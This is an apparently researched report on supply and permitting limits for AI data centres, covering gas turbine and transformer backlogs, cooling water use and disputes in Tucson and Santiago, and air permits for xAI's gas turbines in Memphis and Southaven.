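| Date | What GE Vernova had left to sell |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nothing through 2028 and less than 10% of 2029 |
| April 2026 | 10 GW in 2029 and 2030 combined |
| July 2026 | Taking reservations for 2031 |

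The first row comes from Gas Processing News' *GE Vernova expects 80 GW of gas turbine contracts by year's end* (2025). Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog* reported chief executive Scott Strazik's prediction that GE Vernova would be sold out through 2030 by the end of 2026. By July the company was already selling slots for 2031.

If supply and demand were in balance, the first year with open delivery slots would move one year later each year, and the wait would stay the same. Instead, it moved by more than a year in seven months, so the wait grew. If the market were loosening, the first open year would stay at 2031 throughout 2027, or a manufacturer would again offer slots in 2030. Either factory expansion or cancelled reservations could create such openings, so shipment data would be needed to tell which.

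Delivery dates also depend on customers' own schedules. Strazik said in April that many customers had chosen 2030 over 2029 because they needed time to arrange construction. He added that in many projects the turbine was not the "gating item", the step that holds up the rest, because building, permits and fuel supply took about three years. Delivering the turbines earlier would not have given those customers power plants sooner. His account is more credible because it runs against his interest, since he benefits when customers fear a shortage.

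Prices respond faster than the total, because a manufacturer can raise them on the next contract. ServerNews reported that GE Vernova's gas equipment prices had risen by more than 20% since the last quarter of 2025, and that the company expected its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. Siemens Energy's customers were still paying extra for early delivery, especially for data centres, and the company said speed mattered more to them than efficiency. There was therefore little sign by the autumn that the new capacity had caught up with demand.

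An average price per kilowatt can also rise because customers buy a different mix of turbines. Suppose large turbines cost $400 per kilowatt and small ones $800. If small turbines grow from 10% to 20% of the capacity sold, the average rises 9%, from $440 to $480, although no price has changed. At GE Vernova, small turbines derived from aircraft engines made up 61 of the 113 units ordered in the second quarter of 2026. According to Storrow (2026), in *Data centers drive gas demand*, customers had ordered 47 turbines a year earlier, 20 of them large, which implies 27 small ones. The share of small turbines by number therefore changed little, so a shift towards them is unlikely to explain most of a 50% rise.

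StatementDog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of the company's earnings call in late 2025, gives the same warning about the mix of machines. It also reports that new reservations were priced higher than existing orders. A published average for the whole backlog would therefore lag behind the price a new customer pays.

The rate at which customers convert reservations into orders shows whether they are willing to commit more money. GE Vernova converted 6 GW in the first quarter of 2026 and 10 GW in the second. The second-quarter figure was about 18% of the reservations it held at the start of that quarter. At that pace, its 63 GW of reservations would take about a year and a half to become orders. Siemens Energy aims to convert its reservations in 6 to 12 months on average. Many of GE Vernova's customers hold slots further in the future and have less reason to sign early,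 so the difference doesn't prove that they are less serious.

If conversions fell while new reservations rose, it would be a warning that the total was becoming weaker. The figures for the first half of 2026 show no such pattern. Cancellations also appear to have been small, because the change in the total was within about 1 GW of contracts signed minus turbines shipped in both quarters.

All of these figures come from companies that benefit when their products seem scarce. A customer who expects to wait until 2031 is more likely to pay a deposit now and less likely to argue about the price, and investors value a company more highly when its future sales look secure. Siemens Energy called the market "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained" when it presented its outlook to investors. Shipments, revenue and forfeited deposits are harder to exaggerate than statements about demand,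 because companies record them in their accounts.

### The turbine boom of 2000 to 2003

The last American turbine boom is a useful test of how well order books predict construction. In the late 1990s, independent power companies expected high electricity prices in newly opened markets, so they ordered turbines in bulk, sometimes before choosing sites. Manufacturers sold out years ahead.

Then wholesale electricity prices fell, and the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Lenders became much less willing to finance plants that had no long-term customers. Developers cancelled and postponed orders, and some tried to resell turbines they no longer needed. Two large power companies, NRG and Mirant, went bankrupt in 2003.

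Construction peaked in 2002, after turbine orders had already fallen sharply. Developers added 58 GW of generating capacity that year, a record at the time, and 57 GW of it was gas, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Completed plants alone would therefore have given a misleading picture of demand for new turbines.

The order books of 2000 and 2001 were thus reliable only for the next year or two, because most of the turbines due then were already in production, while customers could still afford to cancel later orders. By the same reasoning, GE Vernova's 53 GW of firm orders in June 2026 are much better evidence of future power plants than its 63 GW of reservations, and deliveries due in 2027 are more certain than those due in 2031.

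Today's customers may be more dependable. GE Vernova's buyers are spread across 25 countries, and the largest technology companies can pay for turbines without the kind of lending that disappeared in 2002. But many buyers depend, directly or through a utility, on the same forecast of AI demand, so a change in that forecast could affect orders from several kinds of customer at once.

The earlier bust also helps explain why manufacturers hesitate to expand. Turbomachinery Magazine says the industry spent much of the past decade with too many factories for its orders. When analysts asked in July 2026 whether orders had peaked, Strazik answered that the growth was still at an early stage. A chief executive would probably give that answer even if orders had peaked. The company's decision to re-equip old factories instead of building many new ones is consistent with a more cautious view.

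A second bust would at first look like relief to a data-centre developer, because waits would shorten and second-hand turbines would come onto the market. But manufacturers would probably then cancel part of their expansion.

### Transformers and switchgear

A data centre also needs transformers and switchgear (the circuit breakers and other devices that control electrical equipment and disconnect it after a fault). No manufacturer publishes a transformer figure comparable to GE Vernova's total for turbines, so most of the evidence comes from surveys of quoted lead times.

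Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, publishes the most widely cited surveys of delivery times. In the second quarter of 2025, it put the average lead time at 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for power transformers, which connect high-voltage lines to substations, and 144 weeks (about two and three-quarter years) for those that connect power plants to the grid. Lead times had been about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, so they were still growing in 2025, but much more slowly. Its average for high-voltage circuit breakers was about 150 weeks in late 2023. These surveys predate most of the growth in turbine orders described above, and they can't show whether waits improved during 2026.

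If delivery takes 128 weeks, a developer that orders a transformer on the day construction begins will usually finish the building before the transformer arrives. Developers avoid this by ordering before they have all their permits, or by finding temporary units, as Mortenson did at Abilene.

Average delivery times also hide large differences between buyers. Companies with long-term agreements can reserve factory time before they know exactly which transformers they need, while new customers have to take what is left. The StatementDog summary reports that Prolec, GE Vernova's North American transformer maker, had no obvious capacity bottleneck in late 2025. Prolec had just expanded, and the discussion was about its growth rather than individual customers' waits, so this doesn't contradict the surveys.

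GE Vernova booked $2.4 billion of electrical equipment orders from data centres in the first quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, and the total passed $5 billion by the end of June. Prices rose as well as volumes, so the number of transformers and breakers ordered grew by less than the dollar value.

Several expansions are under way, but most will help only from 2028:

- Prolec plans to double its output of medium-sized power transformers in Goldsboro, North Carolina, to 420 a year. Production from the expansion could begin in 2028.
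- GE Vernova is spending about $200 million on a transformer factory in Vietnam, which should be fully running in 2028. It will mainly serve long-distance transmission projects in Asia, so it will do little directly for American data centres.
- Trench Group, a German company, expects its new factory in Charlotte, North Carolina, to start making parts for the highest-voltage American lines in late 2027.

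Trench makes bushings, the insulated fittings that carry a conductor through the metal wall of a transformer. A factory can't finish a transformer without them, even if it has enough steel, copper and workers. In October 2026 GE Vernova agreed to buy Trench for $9 billion and described the purchase as increasing its capacity. The purchase does not by itself increase the industry's supply of bushings, although GE Vernova may later invest in more production.

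Trench's accounts suggest that parts are scarce too. It has about $5 billion in backlog and long-term agreements, compared with annual revenue of a little over €1 billion, or about $1.1 billion at the exchange rate GE Vernova used. That is about 4.5 years of work at the current rate, or about 2.6 years at the $1.9 billion in revenue Trench expects in 2028. As with turbines, the second figure depends on the expansion going as planned. Some of the agreements extend into the 2030s, so neither figure shows how long a new order would take.

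Solid-state transformers, which use electronic switches to convert power, could eventually reduce demand for conventional transformers inside data centres. Turbomachinery Magazine reported in July that GE Vernova expected its first orders as soon as 2027. By the end of October, one cloud company had already ordered a 6 MW unit, according to ServerNews. A unit that size could supply about half a percent of the Abilene campus's power, so the order is a test of the technology and doesn't noticeably ease the shortage.

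### Smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells

Developers who can't wait for a large turbine can combine many smaller ones. Baker Hughes, better known for oilfield equipment, sold ten turbines that will together supply up to 250 MW to data centres in Georgia and Texas, according to JPT's *Gas Turbine Order Furthers Baker Hughes’ Attention on Data Centers*. The first deliveries are due in 2027, about four years before the first year GE Vernova has open for new reservations. Baker Hughes also doubled its three-year target for data-centre orders to $3 billion.

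Small turbines avoid the wait but use more fuel. A simple turbine of this type turns about 30% of its fuel's energy into electricity. A large plant that also uses the exhaust heat can reach about 60%, so the small turbines burn roughly twice as much gas for the same electricity. A developer may accept this for a few years if expensive chips would otherwise sit idle. The small turbines also need air permits, which can use up some of the time saved.

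Piston engines are another option. Developers can install them in small groups and start the first ones while they wait for the rest, and if one engine fails, the site loses only a small part of its power. They need more frequent maintenance than large turbines, and a 1 GW campus might need dozens or hundreds of them.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom Energy, an American manufacturer, announced in July 2025 that it could supply an entire data centre for Oracle within 90 days, a short wait compared with that for any large turbine. Later that year it planned to double its factory capacity to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, but this is only a tenth of the annual output GE Vernova was aiming for in 2026. If many developers switched to fuel cells at once, they could soon create another queue.

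The substitutes make the shortage of large turbines less of a limit on data centres than a 2031 delivery date suggests. They also make the shortage harder to measure, because a developer may buy small turbines to start in 2027 and keep a reservation for a large one in 2031. Both order books then grow, even though the site will eventually need only one set of machines. If large turbines became easier to get, orders for small ones would probably fall first, since fewer customers would accept double the fuel use to avoid the wait.

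## Water permits and water supply agreements

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which a data centre has to remove. Some sites evaporate millions of litres of water a day to do this, while others, such as Abilene, use almost none. A site's water records therefore depend on its cooling system as well as its size.

### How cooling uses water

In an AI data centre, air or liquid carries heat away from the chips to equipment outside the building. An evaporative system removes the heat by evaporating water in a cooling tower. A dry system blows outside air over sealed pipes, often with help from a chiller, a large refrigeration machine.

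The term "closed loop" describes only the sealed pipes that collect heat from the computers. Those pipes may pass their heat to an evaporative tower, which consumes water, so a closed-loop site uses little water only if it cools the loop with air.

Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat, so removing 1 kWh takes about 1.5 litres. A tower needs some extra water to flush out the minerals that evaporation leaves behind. A common planning figure for a site that relies on evaporation is 1.8 litres for each kWh its computers use. With 100 MW of IT power running all day, the calculation is:

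100,000 kW × 24 hours × 1.8 litres per kWh = 4.32 million litres a day

Withdrawal is all the water a site takes in. Consumption is the part that does not return to the local supply, mostly because it evaporates. If three-quarters of the 4.32 million litres evaporates and the rest goes to a sewer, the site withdraws 4.32 million litres but consumes 3.24 million, so two reports about the same site can differ by a quarter if they use different measures.

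Large companies report much lower averages than 1.8 litres per kWh, because many of their sites cool with outside air for most of the year and evaporate water only in hot weather. Microsoft reported 0.30 for its 2024 financial year and Amazon reported 0.15 for 2024. Berkeley Lab estimates that US data centres used 66 billion litres of water and 176 billion kWh of electricity in 2023, an average of about 0.38.

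| Site or group | Litres per kWh | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Site relying on evaporation | 1.8 | Planning figure |
| All US data centres, 2023 | about 0.38 | Estimated water use ÷ all electricity used |
| Microsoft, financial year 2024 | 0.30 | Company average |
| Amazon, 2024 | 0.15 | Company average |
| Abilene, one building | less than 0.0001 | Crusoe's maintenance figure ÷ electricity at full IT power |

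The company averages combine evaporative and dry sites, so they do not show the range for either design. The Abilene figure leaves out the water needed to first fill the building's loop, but this is less than an evaporative site of the same size would use in a day.

Dry cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, and the difference is greatest on hot days. In hot weather, an air-cooled chiller removes roughly 3 units of heat for each unit of electricity, while a chiller with an evaporative tower removes about 5, including its pumps and fans. Removing 100 MW of heat would therefore take 33 MW with dry cooling and 20 MW with evaporation. A site limited to 133 MW of grid power could run 100 MW of computers with dry cooling or about 111 MW with evaporation, ignoring other losses. A developer short of water can thus use dry cooling if it gives up about a tenth of its computing capacity.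 The penalty is smaller in cool weather and for chips that can run with warmer cooling water.

### Four kinds of approval

| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater or river right | Who may take water from a source, and how much | Actual use, and sites that buy water from a utility |
| Utility supply agreement | How much water the utility has promised, and on what terms | Actual use, and terms that the parties keep confidential |
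| Discharge permit | What the site may release into a sewer or river | Water that evaporates |
| Environmental review | The forecast water use and its likely effects | Projects that fall outside the review rules |

Many data centres, including the Abilene site, buy water from a city that already holds the right to it, so they need no withdrawal permit of their own. A count of withdrawal permits would miss these sites, and the city's records may not separate them from other customers.

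Searching by company name can also fail. The official owner of Google's project in Santiago was a company called Dataluna, and Bobcat Tucson Water LLC owns the wells for a large data centre near Tucson, Arizona.

### Tucson and Project Blue

Project Blue is a data centre campus that Beale Infrastructure is building on 290 acres outside Tucson. In June 2025 Pima County rezoned the land and agreed to sell it. Beale wanted Tucson to annex the site so the company could buy city water.

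The City of Tucson's fact sheet *Project Blue* (2025) lists the project's average water allocations in acre-feet. One acre-foot is about 1.23 million litres.

| Part of the project | Power | Water per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main site, first phase | 250–350 MW | 440 acre-feet |
| Main site, fully built | 400–600 MW | 870 acre-feet |
| Possible second site | 500–700 MW | 1,040 acre-feet |

If the first phase ran at full power all year, 440 acre-feet would equal about 0.18 to 0.25 litres per kWh of total electricity, far below the planning figure of 1.8. The site would have used drinking water for its first two years at most, then reclaimed water, which is mainly treated sewage. Beale promised to pay for an 18-mile pipeline to deliver the reclaimed water.

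The city's figures showed enough reclaimed water for both sites. The City of Tucson's web page *Project Blue* put the supply at about 32,000 acre-feet a year from 2026, of which customers were using 11,000 to 14,000. The two sites would have needed 1,910 acre-feet a year, or about 6% of the supply. City staff were promoting the project at the time, so these figures may have been optimistic, but the margin was large.

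Price was not much of an obstacle either. Under the draft agreement, the project would pay about $750 per acre-foot, on top of normal rates, to replace the water it used. For the first phase, that would come to $330,000 a year, on an investment of $3.6 billion.

On 6 August 2025 the Tucson city council ended the talks on Project Blue. City of Tucson's *Motions Adopted Under Aug. 6, 2025, Study Session Item 8/Project Blue* (2025) states that the council "will not consider or approve Project Blue as it has been proposed". The council also told staff to stop negotiating the development agreement and the annexation. It was not ruling on a water permit, and its motion did not find that the city lacked water. AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025) noted that Beale could still build outside the city.

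A second motion sped up work on rules for large water users. The council approved an ordinance later that month, according to KJZZ's *After ousting Project Blue, Tucson adopts new city regulations* (2025).

Beale kept the site but, on 17 September, Beale Infrastructure (2025) announced a closed-loop, air-cooled design that would use no water for industrial cooling beyond the water in the loop. The county's sale agreement had required annexation, but Beale said the parties had waived that condition, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025).

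The project may have lost a major customer because of the change. Construction Reporter's *Giant Project Blue Project in Arizona Moving Forward* cites a Data Center Dynamics report that Amazon pulled out because it found the new cooling technology "unacceptable". If this second-hand account is correct, the change mattered more than the small amount of water involved would suggest.

Work on the site has continued. In July 2026 a local recycling business stopped selling water to the construction crews after a public backlash (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*). By December, crews had drilled wells on the site, and the wells' owner had state permits to pump 96 acre-feet a year (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). That volume is less than a quarter of what the city would have supplied for the first phase.

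Beale now expects to complete the first phase by the end of 2028, but the city's fact sheet had said it could be operating as early as 2027. The refusal may explain some of the delay, but the redesign also coincided with a state decision on the site's power supply, and data centres often miss their early target dates anyway.

The dispute over water changed Project Blue's water supplier and cooling, but did not stop the project or move it to another site. It also shows that a permit count can be misleading. With city water, the project would have needed no well permits for its cooling. It now has well permits but plans to use much less water.

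### Google's data centre in Santiago

Google first switched its project in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, to air cooling two years before the environmental court ruled on the case, as the judgment shows (Segundo Tribunal Ambiental, 2024). Other accounts often say that the court forced Google to stop using water for cooling. *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (Belaich, 2026), for example, puts the ruling before the switch.

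The data centre's original design used cooling towers supplied by three wells. The owner already held rights to the groundwater and had permission to move the pumping to the new site. The aquifer was under severe pressure, and Chile's water authority, the DGA, had restricted new rights there since 2005 before banning them in November 2019.

The developer modelled 30 years of pumping at a maximum of 169 litres per second. Journalists often report this as the site's expected use, but a maximum flow can be much higher than the average. That rate would supply 14.6 million litres a day, enough for about 340 MW of computers at 1.8 litres per kWh. Google's later design has backup generators totalling about 120 MW. The two designs may differ in size, but the gap suggests average use would have been well below 169 litres per second.

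During the environmental review, the DGA objected on 31 January 2020 that it could not rule out a significant impact from a forecast 60 cm drop in the water level. A week later, after the environmental assessment agency, the SEA, asked for clarification, the DGA largely withdrew the objection. It reasoned that nobody had paid the fee for leaving the water rights unused, so their previous holders were presumably already pumping the water. If so, the data centre would not increase total pumping. Regional authorities approved the project on 24 February.

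Residents and the local council challenged the approval. In February 2022, while the case was under way, the developer asked the SEA whether it could replace the towers with air-cooled equipment. The SEA replied in June that the change needed no environmental review. The local council and all but one of the other claimants then withdrew. The council said it did so because the project would no longer use groundwater.

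On 26 February 2024, the court ruled partly in favour of the remaining claimant. It found the DGA's reasoning contradictory because the agency had earlier insisted that holding a water right did not exempt a project from environmental review. It also noted that the DGA had no field measurements to confirm its assumption about past pumping. The court held that such a vulnerable aquifer required a worst-case assessment that included the effects of climate change.

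The court annulled part of the approval over the project's water use and suspended the rest until the authorities completed a new assessment that considered any change in the cooling system. The developer by then planned to use air cooling instead of that water, but the court ruled that this did not settle the matter because the SEA's 2022 reply had not changed the original approval.

In September 2024 Google abandoned the old application and said it would start again with an air-cooled design at the same location, according to bne IntelliNews' *Google scraps $200mn Chile data centre plan over environmental concerns* (2024). On 16 October 2026, the SEA decided that the new design did not need an environmental assessment. OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026) reports that the design has 63 air coolers that use no water.

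The new design avoided review partly because, in January 2026, Chile raised the amount of flammable material that triggers one from 80 to 1,000 tonnes. The site would store about 696 tonnes of diesel for its generators, so under the old limit it would have needed a review even without using groundwater.

Data centres in Chile may still need an environmental review, although the higher fuel limit will exempt many sites that would once have needed one. Chile has never had a specific review category for data centres, and the Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental (SEA) judges each one by its parts, according to the law firm Carey in *Dirección Ejecutiva del SEA publica criterio de evaluación*. The SEA's official notice from February, *Tiene presente la observancia del criterio de evaluación en el SEIA* (2026), announces guidance on which categories could still apply. El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones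 denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026) reports opponents' argument that a change in February removed data centres from review altogether, but this overstates the change.

The water dispute stopped Google's original approval but did not make Google move the project. The dispute itself, rather than the judgment, probably also prompted the change in cooling. More than six and a half years passed between the first approval and the 2026 decision. But the court had refused to suspend the approval while it heard the case, so its ruling can't explain why Google had not built the site by February 2024.

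### What Texas has learned

In April 2026, Texas's utility commission and water development board released a survey asking data centre operators about their water consumption, cooling, electricity demand and on-site power. Only 28 companies had replied by late August, and most operators had ignored the state's requests, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

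Even accurate answers from 28 companies would be a poor basis for a state total. Companies with dry cooling have more reason to reply, because their figures look good. If the companies that replied averaged 0.1 litres per kWh and the rest averaged 1.0, applying 0.1 to all of them would greatly understate water use.

The governor's audit has more force, because operators need ERCOT's approval to connect. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), its questions on planned water use and cooling technology apply to computing sites of about 25 MW or more that ERCOT has not yet energised. The audit will therefore collect plans for future sites but will not provide the missing data on water use at existing ones. ERCOT was working with a consultant on ways to check some of the answers but had published no results by the start of December.

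A useful follow-up would compare the planned figures with meter readings after the sites open. It would also need to separate drinking water from reclaimed water. Average use and use on the hottest day would need separate figures too, because a city can have enough water over a year and still lack the pipes or treatment capacity to meet peak demand.

### Disclosure rules and missing counts

Under a broader rule, the European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their water use each year, although the public sees only combined figures. California's legislature passed a reporting bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. Tucson's ordinance covers large water users in one city, and the Texas audit is a one-off ordered by the governor, so neither creates a continuing national record.

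There also appears to be no systematic count of water approvals and refusals for data centres, in the United States or worldwide. It would need to list every application, with the volume requested, the cooling design, the decision and what the developer did next. This would be hard to compile because cities, counties, states and private utilities all hold parts of the record. Even a complete count would miss developers who rejected a dry location before applying.

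Even the result of an application can be difficult to classify. The developers in Tucson and Santiago both kept their sites and switched to air cooling, but a simple count might record only a refusal in Tucson and an annulment followed by an exemption in Santiago.

### Local effects and national capacity

Water permits are a better guide to where and how companies build than to how much capacity a country will have. Berkeley Lab estimated that American data centres used 66 billion litres of water in 2023, less than half of what the country's public water systems withdrew per day in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey. The estimate excludes water used by power plants, and AI has grown quickly since 2023. Even a tenfold increase would be small nationally, but it could overwhelm a small town's water supply or a depleted aquifer.

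Developers can also avoid most local water limits by using dry cooling. Under the earlier assumptions, 10 GW of computers would need 13.3 GW of power on the hottest days with dry cooling and 12 GW with evaporative cooling, so water restrictions that forced all of them to use dry cooling would add 1.3 GW to the country's power needs on those days. Where the grid has no spare power, a water restriction could therefore reduce computing capacity even if no data centre runs out of water.

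Tucson and Santiago are weak evidence of how often this substitution works, because both are well-known cases in which the developer could afford a redesign. Smaller companies may abandon their projects instead. Evidence that water was limiting national capacity would include repeated refusals of air-cooled projects for lack of water, or many developers leaving dry regions for places where they had to wait longer for power.

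## Air permits for on-site gas plants and local planning decisions

A data centre with its own gas plant needs an air permit, and almost every data centre needs a local government's consent to use the land. Developers usually apply for both well before the site is running, so the applications can be an early sign of new capacity. But these records can overstate or understate capacity, because some developers never build what they have permission for, and at least one has run turbines without a permit.

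### Why developers build their own plants

On-site generation lets a data centre start before its grid connection is ready. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) sets out a typical schedule. The site starts after about 24 months on gas turbines or engines, with batteries to smooth sudden changes in demand. The developer installs the main transformer by about month 36, and grid power arrives between months 48 and 60, two to three years after the site starts. On-site generation also postpones the need for a large transformer, because the early equipment runs at a lower voltage than the transmission lines.

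Private plants generally cost more than a grid connection. Musfika Mishi of BloombergNEF called speed the biggest reason for building them, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

In its November 2026 research, BloombergNEF counted 181 GW of gas plants announced alongside data centres worldwide, including 165 GW in the United States. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) stresses that the total is not a forecast of what developers will build. Much less capacity has reached the later stages of development.

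| Stage in the United States | Capacity | Who counted it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 165 GW | BloombergNEF |
| Announced, separate count | over 115 GW | Reported by Newsroom America |
| Permitted | Spread across state and local files | Individual regulators |
| Under construction | 15.8 GW | Cleanview, a market research firm |
| Running | 4.9 GW | Cleanview |

The two announced totals differ by about 50 GW, probably because the researchers used different rules for which proposals to count. The 20.7 GW running or under construction is 13% of the 165 GW total and 18% of the 115 GW total. Turbine supply alone will probably keep developers from finishing most of the rest soon. The American proposals exceed the 122 GW that GE Vernova had under contract for all its customers worldwide in September.

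Martos, in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, an analysis for the research group Global Energy Monitor, found that the announced gas capacity tied to US data centres nearly doubled in six months. Total US gas capacity in development, including projects for other users, rose by half to 378 GW.

This growth doesn't clearly show whether the power limit is loosening. More announcements suggest that the grid is still slow, because developers would have little reason to pay extra for their own plants if it could connect them quickly. But every plant that starts running lets a data centre open despite the slow grid. The announced total is therefore more useful for judging grid delays, and the running total for judging whether on-site plants are getting data centres round them. A fall in announcements could mean that grid connections had become faster, or that developers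 couldn't get turbines, gas pipelines or permits.

Some of these plants are meant to run only until the site is connected to the grid. BloombergNEF warns that many may keep running afterwards because they will be cheap to operate once the owner has paid for them. A site that kept its plant might then draw much less from the grid than it had requested, another reason to discount the load queues.

### How an American air permit works

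State or local agencies issue most air permits under the federal Clean Air Act. The number of steps depends mainly on the plant's "potential to emit", the pollution it would produce in a year if it ran as much as its equipment and permit allowed. For most new gas turbines, the process is as follows:

1. The developer chooses the number and model of turbines and calculates their potential to emit each pollutant.
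2. If any regulated pollutant could reach 250 tons a year, the plant is a major source. Below that it is a minor source. The threshold is lower for some kinds of plant and in areas where the air already fails federal standards. Separate limits apply to especially toxic pollutants such as formaldehyde: 10 tons a year of one, or 25 tons of all of them together.
3. The developer of a major source must use the best available pollution controls and show with a computer model that the plant won't push the area's air past federal standards.
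4. The agency writes a draft permit, and the public can comment on it. There may also be a hearing.
5. The agency or a permit board decides. A permit lists the approved turbines and sets limits on their emissions, and opponents can appeal.
6. The developer builds the plant, certifies the construction and applies for an operating permit.

The 250-ton threshold gives developers a strong reason to add pollution controls or limit running hours. Suppose each turbine could emit 60 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Four turbines could emit 240 tons and would be a minor source, but a fifth would raise the total to 300 tons and make the plant a major source. With equipment that removed 90% of these emissions, each turbine could emit only 6 tons, and 41 turbines would stay under the threshold. A minor permit can therefore cover a very large plant. At Abilene, Crusoe obtained minor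 permits for its first 10 turbines without public notice, then needed a major permit for another 41.

The Clean Air Act gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application for a major source. The year excludes the months a developer spends preparing the application, and any appeal. Permits for minor sources are usually faster.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains its Grok chatbot in Memphis, Tennessee. It opened its first data centre there, Colossus 1, in 2024, using gas turbines for power. NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), from the civil rights organisation's lawsuit over a second plant, alleges that xAI had 16 turbines with a capacity of about 105 MW by August 2024 and 35 with 421 MW by the end of March 2025, all without air permits. An xAI subsidiary eventually obtained a permit for a different set of turbines, which limits their emissions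 to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

In March 2025, the permit files therefore left out about 421 MW of generating capacity that was already on site. The permit came later, so in this case it was a lagging indicator.

### Southaven's temporary plant

xAI put a power plant for its second data centre, Colossus 2, about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Its subsidiary MZX Tech bought the land in July 2025. On 25 July xAI told the state's environmental regulator, MDEQ, that it could run turbines there without a permit. MDEQ agreed four days later, on condition that each turbine stayed on its trailer and remained for no more than 12 months. MDEQ treated turbines that met these conditions as "mobile sources", which Mississippi exempts from air permits.

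The first three turbines arrived on 1 August. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which the company and the state signed in July 2026, lists every temporary turbine with its expected output and arrival date. The totals below are sums of its entries.

| Date | Turbines on site | Expected output | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | 364 MW | First month of deliveries |
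| 6 January 2026 | 27 | 505 MW | MDEQ was reviewing a separate permanent plant |
| 14 April 2026 | 37 | 805 MW | NAACP filed its lawsuit |
| End of May 2026 | 58 | 1,387 MW | NAACP had asked the court to halt the pollution |
| 15 July 2026 | 69 | 1,702 MW | Last day for additions under the order |

The site had 18 turbines within about a month of the land purchase, though not all of them ran immediately. Ghosh and colleagues allow 24 months for a first phase. Thermal images from 31 October 2025 showed at least nine turbines operating, and a consultant for xAI told the state in December that the first 18 were operational. The speed came partly from using trailer-mounted turbines and partly from not waiting for a permit.

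Rozier (2026) reports in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* that when the number of turbines reached 46 in May, MDEQ said xAI did not have to notify the state before adding more. Asked whether there was a limit, the agency said it was "evaluating the situation". Outside observers could also fall behind. The NAACP counted 27 turbines in a satellite image from 7 April, but according to the state's later list, 37 had arrived by then. Some of the uncounted turbines may have been elsewhere on the property or not yet in place.

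### The permit for the permanent plant

While the temporary turbines ran, MZX Tech applied for a major-source permit for a permanent plant on the same land. The board approved 41 turbines with a total capacity of 1,200 MW and limited nitrogen oxide emissions to about 423 tons a year.

The state took about seven months to process the application, well under the one-year legal limit. MDEQ sent a draft to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on 22 December 2025 and asked for comments by 6 January. Its managers wanted to open the draft for public comment by 15 January, according to emails quoted in Our Tupelo's *State board approves xAI permit, Southaven community left with dread* (2026). MDEQ held a hearing in Southaven on 17 February. The permit board unanimously approved the plant at a meeting in Jackson on 10 March, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants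 xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. The permit was issued the next day.

Opponents thought the state had rushed the permit. An EPA employee's email referred to a "rush to get this permit finalized", and NAACP's *Letter of Protest on Election Day Hearing* (2026) objected that MDEQ had given five days' notice of the March meeting. MDEQ told the Tri-State Defender that the emails were about scheduling and that the company's building timetable depended partly on the one-year limit for the temporary turbines. If so, the exemption put pressure on the state to finish the permit, because if the permanent plant was late, the state would have had to extend the exemption or let the data centre lose power. On 9 April, NAACP (2026) and two local groups appealed against the permit.

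The permanent plant was late anyway, and in its July order the state blamed "supply chain challenges" for delays to some of the 41 turbines. It let 13 temporary units stay beyond 12 months, three of them for an extra five months. A permit can therefore remove a legal obstacle without bringing power sooner if turbine supply is the limiting factor.

The permit gave the exact number of turbines, their total capacity and the site, which made it more specific than almost any entry in a load queue. But issued permits did not show what was installed at Southaven. In February 2026 a search for them would have found nothing there, although 27 turbines were on site. On 11 March the same search would have found 1,200 MW that had not yet been built. Adding the permitted plant to the temporary turbines would also overstate capacity, because xAI intends the plant to replace them.

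### Are the turbines mobile?

The NAACP's lawsuit depends on the meaning of "mobile". Federal rules for gas turbines define a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it sits on a vehicle for portability. The NAACP argues that a turbine on a parked trailer is therefore stationary. It also argues that Mississippi's rules do not exempt temporary plants, so the 12-month condition is irrelevant. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, the case page of the NAACP's lawyers at Earthjustice, says in a caption that the EPA also ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run.

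xAI replied that it had relied on the state's letter. A legal commentary published in April, Green Building Law Update's *Why xAI Is Likely to Prevail in NAACP Data Center Lawsuit* (2026), predicted that the company would win. It described the turbines as modular units bridging the time until a grid connection was ready. The state's order weakens that description, because it names the 41 permitted turbines, rather than the grid, as the site's permanent power source.

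The dispute also affects pollution. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines, with 495 MW of capacity, could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The permanent plant, with 1,200 MW, may emit about 423 tons a year, so the temporary plant could emit about ten times as much per megawatt. Both figures are maximums, and the first is the plaintiffs' estimate. But the gap is plausible, because only 14 of the temporary turbines had the catalytic equipment that removes most nitrogen oxides.

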